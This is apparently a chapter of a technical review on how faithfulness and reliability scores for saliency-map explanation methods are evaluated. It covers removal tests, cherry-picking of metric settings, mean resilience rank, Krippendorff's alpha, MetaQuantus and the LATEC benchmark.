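This only weakly supports the claim of greater accuracy. All the disagreement is among the five middle methods, whose overlaps differ by only 0.004, so the supposedly correct order among them is close to a tie. The outlines also show what pathologists look for rather than what the classifier uses.

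The realism check has a similar weakness. It used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare each altered image with the original. Painted tissue scored 0.038 after the first band, and blur, the next best, scored 0.070. But leaving the tumour untouched would score a perfect 0, so a low value doesn't show that the tumour is gone.

The main reason to use healthy tissue as the replacement is that it tests whether the classifier would still predict a tumour if the region were normal. A pathologist would have no reason to ask what it would predict if the region were black or grey. Using healthy tissue requires a generative model for each kind of data and much more computation, which Afshar and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical for large datasets.

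Researchers haven't agreed on a standard replacement value since then. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) perturbs pixels instead of deleting them, so the evaluator has to choose a perturbation strength instead of a replacement value. In 2025 Klotz and colleagues warned that explanation methods and scores designed for ordinary photographs may not suit satellite and aerial images. The general definition of the MoRF test in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still specifies the replacement only as "a placeholder value".

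## Choosing settings so that a given method wins

An evaluator can try several settings and report the ones that favour a particular method. To test the effect of this, Wickstrøm and colleagues searched 18 common versions of one faithfulness score for the one that most favoured each of three explanation methods. The search put a different method in first place in three of the eight cases where that was possible. The raw scores changed far more than the rankings, but much of the change in scores came from summing the faithfulness curve over more or fewer steps.

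### Two searches over 18 versions of one score

The study used 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, 500 from PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels) and 100 from ImageNet. A LeNet, a small early convolutional network, classified the first three datasets, and a ResNet-18 classified ImageNet. The explanation methods were LRP, Saliency (the gradient) and KernelSHAP.

Every version of the score removed the most relevant features first, continued until the whole image was gone, and used the area under the curve, so lower was better. Three settings varied:

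- The group size was 14, 28 or 56 pixels on the small images and 112, 224 or 448 on ImageNet.
- The replacement value was Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blur.
- Normalisation was on or off.

The starting version, based on a survey of the literature, had the middle group size, uniform noise and no normalisation. Let $F_m(a)$ be the score of method $m$ under version $a$, and $A$ the set of allowed versions. The first search improves one method's score on its own:

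$$\min_{a \in A} F_m(a)$$

The second improves it relative to its rivals:

$$\min_{a \in A} \Big( F_m(a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F_{m'}(a) \Big)$$

The paper defines both for scores where higher is better, so the signs are reversed here. The second search can help a method by improving its score or by worsening its rivals' scores. The network and the maps stay the same throughout.

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose faithfulness scores because they have at least three settings, whereas scores that check whether a map highlights a known region often have one or none. Allowing both removal orders and both ways of summarising the curve would have increased their set of versions to 72.

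### Why a lower area shows little

The first search lowered all 12 scores by 66% to 82%. On MNIST, LRP fell from 25.20 to 7.86, Saliency from 20.23 to 6.80 and KernelSHAP from 23.94 to 8.01. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against comparing the new scores between methods, because each may come from a different version. For the same reason, the old and new scores of a single method aren't comparable either.

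Much of the problem is the number of steps. The area appears to be a plain sum over the curve, without division by its width:

$$F = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\hat{y}_k + \hat{y}_{k+1}}{2}$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so groups of 14 pixels give 56 outputs with 55 intervals between them, groups of 28 give 28 outputs with 27 intervals, and groups of 56 give 14 outputs with 13 intervals. The same curve would have about four times as much area with groups of 14 as with groups of 56.

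The paper doesn't list which version each search chose, but its MNIST results fit this explanation closely. The second row below comes from the search that favoured Saliency and the third from the one that favoured KernelSHAP. Their group sizes are inferred from the scores. The last three columns divide each area by the number of intervals:

| Pixels per group | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | LRP, average | Saliency, average | KernelSHAP, average |
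|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (starting version) | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 14 (inferred) | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 56 (inferred) | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The raw scores differ by a factor of four, but the averages are almost identical. So group size had very little effect on these results apart from changing the scale.

Searching for the lowest raw area will therefore nearly always lead to the largest groups. For LRP on MNIST, increasing the group size from 28 to 56 pixels would lower the score from 25.20 to about 12.1 with no real change in the curve. The rest of the fall, to 7.86, corresponds to a drop in the average output from 0.93 to 0.60, presumably because of a different replacement value.

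Even that drop doesn't show that LRP's maps are better than they first appeared. A replacement that disrupts the network more lowers the curve for any map, including a random one, and the study has no random control. To compare scores across versions, an evaluator would at least need to divide each area by its number of intervals and report a random map's score with the same replacement.

### Three new winners out of eight

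The second search compares methods within a single version, so a change of scale can't affect who wins. This table shows which method came first:

| Dataset | Starting version | Search for LRP | Search for Saliency | Search for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
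| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

The favoured method came first in 7 of the 12 searches. It had already been first in four of those (Saliency on three datasets and LRP on PneumoniaMNIST), so searching produced a new winner in three of the eight cases where it could have.

In three of the four cases where the favoured method was already ahead, all three scores roughly doubled, as they would if the search had only switched to smaller groups. For example, Saliency's lead over KernelSHAP on MNIST grew from 3.71 to 7.68, although neither method's average output changed much.

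Of the three new wins, LRP's on MNIST is the most convincing, with 37.79 against 46.23 for Saliency. On PneumoniaMNIST, Saliency beat KernelSHAP in one search (19.61 to 19.99) and lost to it in the other (19.95 to 19.55). These margins are about 2%, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Two of the replacement values are random noise and KernelSHAP samples at random, so a repeat could reverse either result. LRP's ranking changed more on this dataset, falling from first place to a distant third in both searches.

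Wickstrøm and colleagues write that on some tasks most of the three methods can be made to win, that on PneumoniaMNIST all three can, and that ImageNet leaves less room to change the winner. The table supports these claims, but it gives less support to their broader statement that the evaluation outcome "can not be trusted", because Saliency remained first on FashionMNIST and ImageNet in every search.

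The published scores also don't fit the formula for the second search. With two rivals, doubling every score doubles the difference between the rivals' total and the method's own score, so the formula favours small groups whichever method is ahead. But the search for KernelSHAP on MNIST halved every score. All 12 results fit a search that subtracts the average of the rivals' scores instead of their sum. With an average, more steps help a method that is ahead by widening its lead, and fewer steps help one that is behind by narrowing the gap.

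This kind of search compares the favoured method with the average of its rivals, so it can miss a version where that method comes first. On FashionMNIST, the search for LRP chose a version where LRP scored 35.42, slightly behind Saliency's 34.75 but far ahead of KernelSHAP's 41.42. It would have passed over a version where LRP narrowly beat both. The search for KernelSHAP on this dataset could have missed a win in the same way. In the other three failures, the favoured method scored worse than the average of its rivals. Any version where it came first would have beaten that average, so the search would have preferred it. So if the search covered all 18 versions, the true number of possible new winners is between three and five out of eight.

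### What normalisation can and cannot change

Normalisation usually means applying the same function $h$ to every number in a map. Suppose $h$ is strictly increasing, so that a larger number always stays larger:

1. If $e_i > e_j$, then $h(e_i) > h(e_j)$, so the features keep their order.
2. The same order gives the same groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$.
3. The same groups give the same altered images, and therefore the same outputs and the same area.

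Min–max scaling, standardising and dividing by the largest absolute value all have the form $h(e) = ae + b$ with $a > 0$, so they cannot change a removal curve, with two minor exceptions. Rounding or cutting off extreme values can create ties, and a random replacement value changes the outputs slightly each time the evaluator draws new noise.

Taking absolute values is different because it can change the order in which features are removed. Suppose a model outputs 0.4 plus the contributions of three features, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and the map gives exactly these contributions. With signs kept, the evaluator removes the features in that order, and the output goes from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The area under this curve, scaled to a width of 1, is 0.33. With absolute values, the evaluator removes the third feature before the second, and the output goes from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The area rises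 to 0.43, which is a worse score, even though the map gave the exact contributions.

If the summary is a correlation with the attribution totals, it depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Under $h(e) = ae + b$, the total for a group of $C$ features changes from $\tilde{e}_k$ to $a\tilde{e}_k + bC$. When all groups are the same size, this scales and shifts every total in the same way, so the Pearson correlation doesn't change. If the groups are image segments of different sizes, $bC$ differs from group to group, and the correlation can change. Squaring the attributions can change the correlation even when the groups are the same size.

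Wickstrøm and colleagues describe their normalisation setting only as true or false, and they don't say in the main text which function they used in the experiments. They mention standardising by the mean and standard deviation as a simple option and note that other researchers use more elaborate ones. They also refer to an appendix that counts how often each setting appeared in the chosen versions, but the workshop's copy of the paper doesn't include it.

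If the function was standardisation, turning it on had no effect beyond chance, and the study compared nine distinct versions, not 18. Hedström and Höhne are among the creators of Quantus, a related library of explanation scores. *Tutorial ImageNet Quantification with Quantus* has one switch for normalisation and another for absolute values, which suggests that they are separate choices, but the tutorial is not the code for the study.

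### The mean resilience rank

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed version and averaging the ranks. For $M$ methods, the mean resilience rank of method $m$ is

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

where $R_m(a)$ is 0 for the method with the lowest score under version $a$ and $M - 1$ for the one with the highest. For an area under MoRF, low is good. Because ranks ignore scale, the number of steps can no longer inflate a lead. These are the reported means and standard deviations:

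| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.37 ± 0.33 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.31 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.37 ± 0.31 | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.33 | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| All four | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.41 ± 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |

The paper concludes that LRP does best overall, closely followed by KernelSHAP, and that Saliency is consistently worse. With three methods, though, the worst possible value is 0.67, and a method ranked at random in each version would average 0.33. The overall values for LRP and KernelSHAP are close to 0.33, and the difference between them is much smaller than the spread.

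Some of the numbers can't be right. A standard deviation of 0.00 means that a method had the same rank in every version. The only possible values in a single version are 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so LRP can't have 0.21 ± 0.00 or 0.26 ± 0.00. The means for each dataset should also add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

The ImageNet row also conflicts with the searches. Saliency has the worst mean rank in that row, but it came first on ImageNet in every search, including those meant to favour its rivals. With a mean of 0.41 over 18 versions, it must have lost first place in at least 11 of them, and the searches for LRP and KernelSHAP should have found one of those versions. Ranking the methods separately for each image could explain the difference, but the formula doesn't do that. Until someone resolves the conflict, the table is poor evidence that LRP is the most reliable of the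 three.

The table contains a hint that normalisation rarely changed the ranks. With 18 versions and three methods, each mean should be a whole number divided by 54. If normalisation never changed a rank, the versions would form 9 identical pairs and that whole number would always be even. Eleven of the 12 means for single datasets fit only an even number, and the twelfth is the impossible 0.21. This would be unlikely if normalisation often changed the ranks, although the table's other errors are a reason for caution.

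When averaging, the evaluator also has to choose which versions to include. On MNIST with groups of 28 pixels, uniform noise ranks Saliency first, KernelSHAP second and LRP third, while blur ranks LRP first, Saliency second and KernelSHAP third. With one version of each, Saliency has the best mean rank, at 0.17 against 0.33 for LRP. If the evaluator adds two more blurs of slightly different widths, and they give the same ranking as the first, LRP wins with 0.17 against 0.25 for Saliency. Each added version looks reasonable, but together they give blur three-quarters of the weight in the average. In the actual study, two of the three replacement values are noise, so noise has two-thirds of the weight.

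The choice of rival methods can also change which method wins. Suppose method A beats method B in three of five versions. If first place counts as 0, their ranks add up to 2 for A and 3 for B, so A wins. Now add method C, which always ranks just behind B. In the two versions that B wins, A drops from second to third, so its total rises to 4 while B's stays at 3. B now has the better mean rank, although neither method's score has changed in any version. A researcher could therefore help a new method by adding a weaker variant of it to the comparison.

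Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks depend on which methods are included, that choosing the versions requires expertise, and that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. They say the remedy leaves "little room for manipulation", but on their poster they say it removes the possibility. The two examples above support the more cautious wording.

Running all 18 versions also takes much more computation. On ImageNet, they need 4,704 runs of the network per map, 21 times the 224 needed for the starting version. For three methods and 100 images, that is 1.4 million runs. If normalisation only rescaled the maps, half of those runs repeated the other half. The symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts one removal order's area from the other's, needs only two curves per map, but it doesn't average over replacement values.

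Wickstrøm and colleagues also propose an open database of standardised results, because mean ranks from different tasks aren't comparable. Duan, Li and colleagues take a similar approach in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. Their open platform, Meta-Rank, compares eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets. A shared platform makes it harder to choose settings that favour one paper's method, but the platform's designers still have to choose the settings.

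### From opportunity to selective reporting

The study shows that a researcher could choose settings to make a method win, but it doesn't show that researchers do this. One way to test that would be to check whether new methods win more often under their inventors' settings than under other common ones. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) presented the same kind of attack and remedy at a second workshop in *The Price of Freedom*, so that paper isn't independent confirmation.

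*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) also argues that without standard scores, researchers can manipulate comparisons between explanation methods. It cites the 2024 study for this claim, so it shows that the concern has spread but adds no evidence of how common the practice is.

Selection can be open and honest. In 2025, Cai and colleagues supported their revised retraining scores by noting that the rankings matched what they expected from theory. Someone who tries several versions of a score and keeps the one that looks most sensible is doing something similar, and readers can't account for this selection unless the paper reports the other versions.

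The documentation for Quantus includes an analysis of how one setting, such as the replacement value, affects the ranking of explanation methods. Software like this makes it easier to report the results for every setting, but also to find the most favourable setting and publish only that result.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, discuss what can happen when one prediction has several possible explanations. A company that has to justify a decision could show the customer whichever explanation suits the company, then choose a score on which that explanation does well.

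## Testing whether the scores themselves are reliable

Researchers can't check a score against correct maps, so they check whether it gives consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that faithfulness scores ranked explanation methods very differently from one image to the next. Two later projects tested more scores. MetaQuantus grades a score by how it responds to small and large disturbances, and the benchmark LATEC compares 20 scores on the same maps. But a consistent score can still be wrong. One of the scores tested in the 2019 paper gave its best results to an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

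### Images as examiners

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their statistics from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. In their analogy, each explanation method is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the score marks the results. They measured three kinds of reliability:

| Kind of reliability | Question | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Do different images rank the methods in the same order? | Krippendorff's alpha |
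| Inter-method | Does an image that scores high with one method also score high with the others? | Spearman correlation |
| Internal consistency | Do two different scores agree about the maps from one method? | Spearman correlation |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The agreement coefficient is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly, about 0 when they are random, and negative when they disagree systematically. Suppose three methods rank in the order A, B, C on two images and B, A, C on a third.

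1. For every pair of images, take the squared difference between the ranks of each method. The first two images agree completely. The third differs from each of them by one rank for A and one for B. The nine squared differences add up to 4, so $D_o = 4/9 \approx 0.44$.
2. Put all nine ranks in one pool and average the squared difference over its 36 pairs, which gives $D_e = 54/36 = 1.5$.
3. Then $\alpha = 1 - 0.44/1.5 \approx 0.70$.

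If the third image had reversed the order completely, alpha would be −0.19. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha calculated this way is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings.

### How well the images agreed

The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on that dataset. Tomsett and colleagues compared the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and a version of SHAP that approximates Shapley values for deep networks. They added an edge detector as a control.

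They measured faithfulness in two ways. The first was the average drop in output over the first $L$ removals, with MoRF and with LeRF. A large drop is good under MoRF and a small one is good under LeRF. The second, called simply "faithfulness", changes one pixel at a time in the intact image and correlates the drops with the attributions. The replacement was either the mean colour or random colours. Some of the alphas were:

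| Score | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

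Researchers often treat scores with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest alpha here is 0.48. The settings also affect reliability. Removing more pixels raised alpha in both removal orders, while random colours lowered it under MoRF and raised it under LeRF. Including the edge detector raised alpha under MoRF because it scored consistently poorly across images.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to how the methods will rank on a new image. That is right for a single image, but it doesn't make the averages themselves unstable. By a standard formula from psychometrics, the average of $k$ examiners has a reliability of

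$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

Even with an alpha of 0.04, the lowest in the table, this gives 0.81 for 100 images and 0.998 for 10,000. An average ranking can therefore be very stable and still give almost no information about which method best explains a particular photograph.

A low alpha also doesn't necessarily mean that the score is unreliable. If one method explains images of frogs better and another explains images of trucks better, even a perfect score would rank the methods differently on different images. Tomsett and colleagues call their analogy imperfect, and it fails here because human examiners are supposed to be marking the same thing.

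### When two scores disagree

The average rankings also depended on the settings. Under MoRF, gradient times input ranked first when the replacement was the mean colour, and SHAP ranked first when it was random colours. Under LeRF, the choice of replacement didn't affect the ranking, but the order was the opposite of MoRF's, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last.

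Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low values to large areas of even colour, and overwriting those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses. Gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative values, so LeRF first removes the evidence against the label, which should raise the network's confidence. But on 59% of the images that confidence was already above 0.99 and could hardly rise further. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the LeRF scores of these two methods were better than random.

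For the maps of a single method, MoRF scores from the two replacements correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. Single-pixel faithfulness correlated with MoRF at only 0.00 to 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues take such low values as evidence that the scores don't measure one underlying quality.

Their correlations between MoRF and LeRF, from 0.11 to 0.77, are harder to interpret. A large drop is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF. Unless the researchers reversed one of the signs, which they don't mention, a positive correlation means that the images with the best MoRF scores tend to have the worst LeRF scores, and the 0.77 for SHAP is strong disagreement. A likely cause is that some predictions drop sharply whichever pixels the evaluator removes.

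Inter-method reliability reached 0.67 for MoRF with 100 pixels, but fragile predictions would also produce a high value. If an image gets a high score with every method, the score may mostly reflect the image, so whether high reliability is good is doubtful. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) nevertheless uses this test and Krippendorff's alpha to check scores.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also uses alpha, but tries to raise it by changing how the classifier is trained. A benchmark on such a classifier may well be more consistent, but its ranking needn't apply to a network trained in the ordinary way. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and were careful about generalising from it, presenting their results as an illustration that scores *can* be unreliable.

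### MetaQuantus: stable when it should be, responsive when it should be

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a framework for testing any score on any attribution method. A reliable score should barely change when a disturbance to the input or the network is minor, and it should change when the disturbance is disruptive. A disturbance is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. An evaluator can check this without knowing the correct explanation.

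The procedure is:

1. Score the maps of several explanation methods on a set of images.
2. Add weak noise, either to the pixels or to the network's weights, then compute the maps and the scores again. Repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with strong noise. For the weights, for example, multiply each one by a random number with mean 1 and a spread parameter of 0.001 for weak noise or 2 for strong noise.
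4. Compute the four numbers below, each between 0 and 1.
5. Average them to get the meta-consistency score, here called the grade.

The four numbers are:

- **Scores alike after weak noise.** This is the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores have shifted. A high p-value means no detectable shift.
- **Scores different after strong noise.** This is 1 minus the average p-value.
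- **Ranks unchanged after weak noise.** This is the share of cases in which a method keeps its rank on an image.
- **Scores worse after strong noise.** This is the share of cases in which the score gets worse.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten scores on ImageNet, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. The table gives four of the ImageNet results, averaged over pixel noise and weight noise. "Pixel flipping" is the area under a MoRF curve. "Faithfulness correlation" removes random subsets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the subset's total attribution. The "pointing game" checks whether the highest-rated pixel lies on the object. The last two rows are for comparison. One is for a score that never changes, and the other gives the values expected from a score that returns random numbers when three methods are ranked.

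| Score | Alike after weak noise | Different after strong noise | Ranks unchanged | Scores worse | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Randomisation test | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Constant score | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
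| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The reference values show how narrow the useful range of grades is. A constant score already gets a grade of 0.5, even though it doesn't depend on the attribution map. Hedström and colleagues tested a constant score and confirmed that it failed both tests of responsiveness.

On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation is hardly distinguishable from random numbers in any column. On the three smaller datasets, it did respond to strong noise, but methods kept their rank in only 18% to 20% of cases, close to the 17% expected by chance with six methods. The weak noise may not cause all of this instability, because the score picks pixels at random and fills them with random values. Running it twice on an undisturbed image could also change the ranking.

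The pointing game has the opposite problem. On MNIST, it had exactly the profile of a constant score under one of the two kinds of noise. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the boxes used as object outlines, which covered about 35% of an MNIST image on average. A poor map can still have its highest value inside a box that large. The score responded much better on the coloured version, where the boxes were smaller.

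Robustness and randomisation scores had the highest grades across the four datasets. Hedström and colleagues still advise against dropping faithfulness scores because, unlike a simple measure of a map's complexity, they measure the link between the explanation and the model's behaviour.

### Does this move the choice of settings up a level?

Hedström and colleagues also used the grade to choose settings. For faithfulness correlation on ImageNet, they tried black, uniform noise and the mean colour, each with four subset sizes from 28 to 128 pixels. The mean colour with 102 pixels had the highest grade. But the twelve grades were similar, which they contrast with earlier studies in which settings made a large difference.

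The two findings don't conflict, because the grade only compares a score with itself after a disturbance. If using black always ranks method A first and using the mean colour always ranks B first, both settings can get the same high grade, and the evaluator still doesn't know which ranking to believe. Similar grades are even less informative in this experiment, since the score was performing near chance.

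MetaQuantus also has its own settings, including the strength of the noise, the number of images, the methods to rank and the equal weight of the four numbers. Hedström and colleagues varied the set of methods and found only a limited effect on the grade. The number of images could matter more, because a p-value depends on sample size. Suppose weak noise shifts a score by a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences. A typical p-value would be about 0.5 with 50 images and 0.002 with 1,024, so the same harmless shift would look like instability only in the larger sample. An entropy-based complexity score on 1,024 MNIST images fits this pattern. It kept every method's rank after weak noise, but in one of the two tests it got only 0.01 for keeping the scores similar.

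A more basic problem is that MetaQuantus requires scores to get worse after strong noise. For a linear model, integrated gradients with a baseline equal to the replacement value predicts the effect of every removal exactly, whatever the weights are. Faithfulness correlation therefore gives its map a perfect 1 before and after the evaluator scrambles the weights. MetaQuantus would count this correct result as a failure to respond. If the other methods' ranks also stayed the same, the grade would be 0.5, the same as for a constant score. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold and that they don't expect the grade to come close to 1.

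The framework does move the choice from how to score explanations to how to test the scores. This still helps, because we can observe whether the predicted class changed, while no observation settles whether black or blur is the better replacement. The grade is most useful for catching a score that behaves like a constant or like random numbers, and it is a weak basis for choosing between scores graded 0.65 and 0.70.

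### LATEC: 20 scores on the same maps

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, which was built to find out how often established scores conflict. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 scores, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity. The data are ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as points in space. With three datasets and three network architectures for each kind of data, there are 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues scored 50 examples for each combination and published all 378,000 results.

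The benchmark varies the data, the networks and the scores, but Klein and colleagues chose each score's settings only once per dataset. It therefore measures how much the scores disagree with each other, rather than how much a single score changes when its replacement value or group size changes.

Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks under different scores varied significantly less than random ranks would, which have a standard deviation of 4.9 when there are 17 methods. On images, they did in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two other SHAP methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four methods, including gradient times input. The ranks in the other 73% weren't necessarily random, because a test based on 3 to 11 ranks can easily miss moderate agreement.

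These are some of the faithfulness ranks on images, where 1 is best:

| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 8 |

(LRP attention combines relevance propagation with a transformer's attention weights.)

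Researchers who reported only sufficiency would recommend LRP and reject LRP attention, while those who reported only ROAD would do the reverse. Across all 11 faithfulness scores, the ranks of LRP attention have a standard deviation of 6.0, which is higher than that of random ranks. Klein and colleagues found that the other attention methods also rank very high on some scores and very low on others, and they warn that selecting a score is riskiest for attention methods.

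KernelSHAP has the most consistent results of the four, mostly because it does badly on nearly every score. Its settings may be the reason, since Klein and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and LIME with only 10 random samples per map, which is very few for estimating the contributions of many image regions. They tested whether reasonable changes to the methods' settings affected the rankings, but only for the top five methods.

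### A ranking that reports its own disagreement

Klein and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging normalised scores, since one extreme value can dominate the average. They propose this instead:

1. For each score, take a method's median over the examples for every combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods, separately for each score.
3. Report the mean and median of each method's ranks, together with their standard deviation.

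The third step is the main improvement. A method that always comes ninth and one that alternates between first and seventeenth have the same mean rank, but standard deviations of 0 and 8. The mean still depends on which versions or scores go into it, as does the mean resilience rank that Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed. Several of LATEC's 11 faithfulness scores remove highly rated pixels in some form, so the mean counts this idea several times.

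The results for volumes show how much a few scores can change the overall ranking. Three of the faithfulness scores rank all 17 methods in the same order, which mostly matches their order in the results table. Three different formulas are unlikely to agree so completely by chance, but software that ranked tied or missing values in listing order would explain the agreement. Without these three scores, LRP attention drops from second to ninth by mean rank, and DeepLIFT, which measures contributions relative to a reference input, rises from fifth to first.

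Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, as a first choice. They say it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. On point clouds, however, its mean faithfulness rank is 8.0 out of 14, and seven methods do better. They also found that adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad to a method didn't substantially improve its faithfulness. By contrast, VarGrad did well under ROAR in 2018, though ROAR retrains the networks and LATEC doesn't.

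Rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures but changed a lot between kinds of data. Grad-CAM was about average for faithfulness on images and poor on volumes. A ranking from ImageNet photographs may therefore not apply to climate data, which is a reason to test methods on the task at hand. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) does this for climate science, using the Quantus library, and concludes that evaluation scores can help researchers choose a method for their own problem.

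### Scores that agree and are wrong

LATEC's three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly on images, all ranking LRP first and Expected Gradients last. Klein and colleagues found this suspicious because the scores also rated Grad-CAM and attention maps as complex, even though the maps looked compact and free of noise. They traced the problem to the scores' shared assumption that pixels are unrelated, which makes a few scattered pixels score better than one connected region. Adding more scores of this type would increase the agreement without fixing the error.

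The edge detector in the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues is a clearer case, because its map doesn't depend on the network and so can't be the best explanation of the network's reasoning. Yet it had the best LeRF scores. Including it slightly raised alpha in most of the LeRF tests with the mean colour, because it consistently ranked high across images. The randomisation test, another example, has one of the best MetaQuantus grades on ImageNet, but the grade doesn't reflect the fact that noisy maps can pass the test. Hedström and colleagues state that reliability doesn't imply validity, and they cite the objections of Binder and colleagues as an example of what their own framework leaves open.

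To test validity, an evaluator needs at least one comparison with a known answer. Zheng and colleagues used sets of increasingly noisy maps and measured agreement with the known order both for the overall result and as an average over separate removal levels. They did both because a score can rank the maps correctly overall but fail at many of the levels.

A simpler test compares a map with its inverse, which ranks the same features in the opposite order. An informative map should score better than its inverse. Removing the inverse's most relevant features first is the same as removing the original's least relevant features first. The difference between the two MoRF areas is therefore the symmetric relevance gain, and the evaluator needs no extra runs if results for both removal orders are already available. But a better score shows only that the order is better than its reverse. The edge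 detector could also score better than its inverse if edges matter to the network, so this test needs a control that does not depend on the network.

Even valid scores can disagree if they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a faithfulness score by three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one and how to combine the results. It proves that any two of the three definitions it examines can rank explanations differently. In the earlier cat network example, removing one ear from the intact picture changes nothing because the other ear is enough, so a single-pixel score treats both ears as irrelevant. A cumulative score also includes the drop of 0.6 that occurs when the second ear is removed as well. Both measurements are correct, but averaging the two rankings would not give a valid measure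 of either effect.
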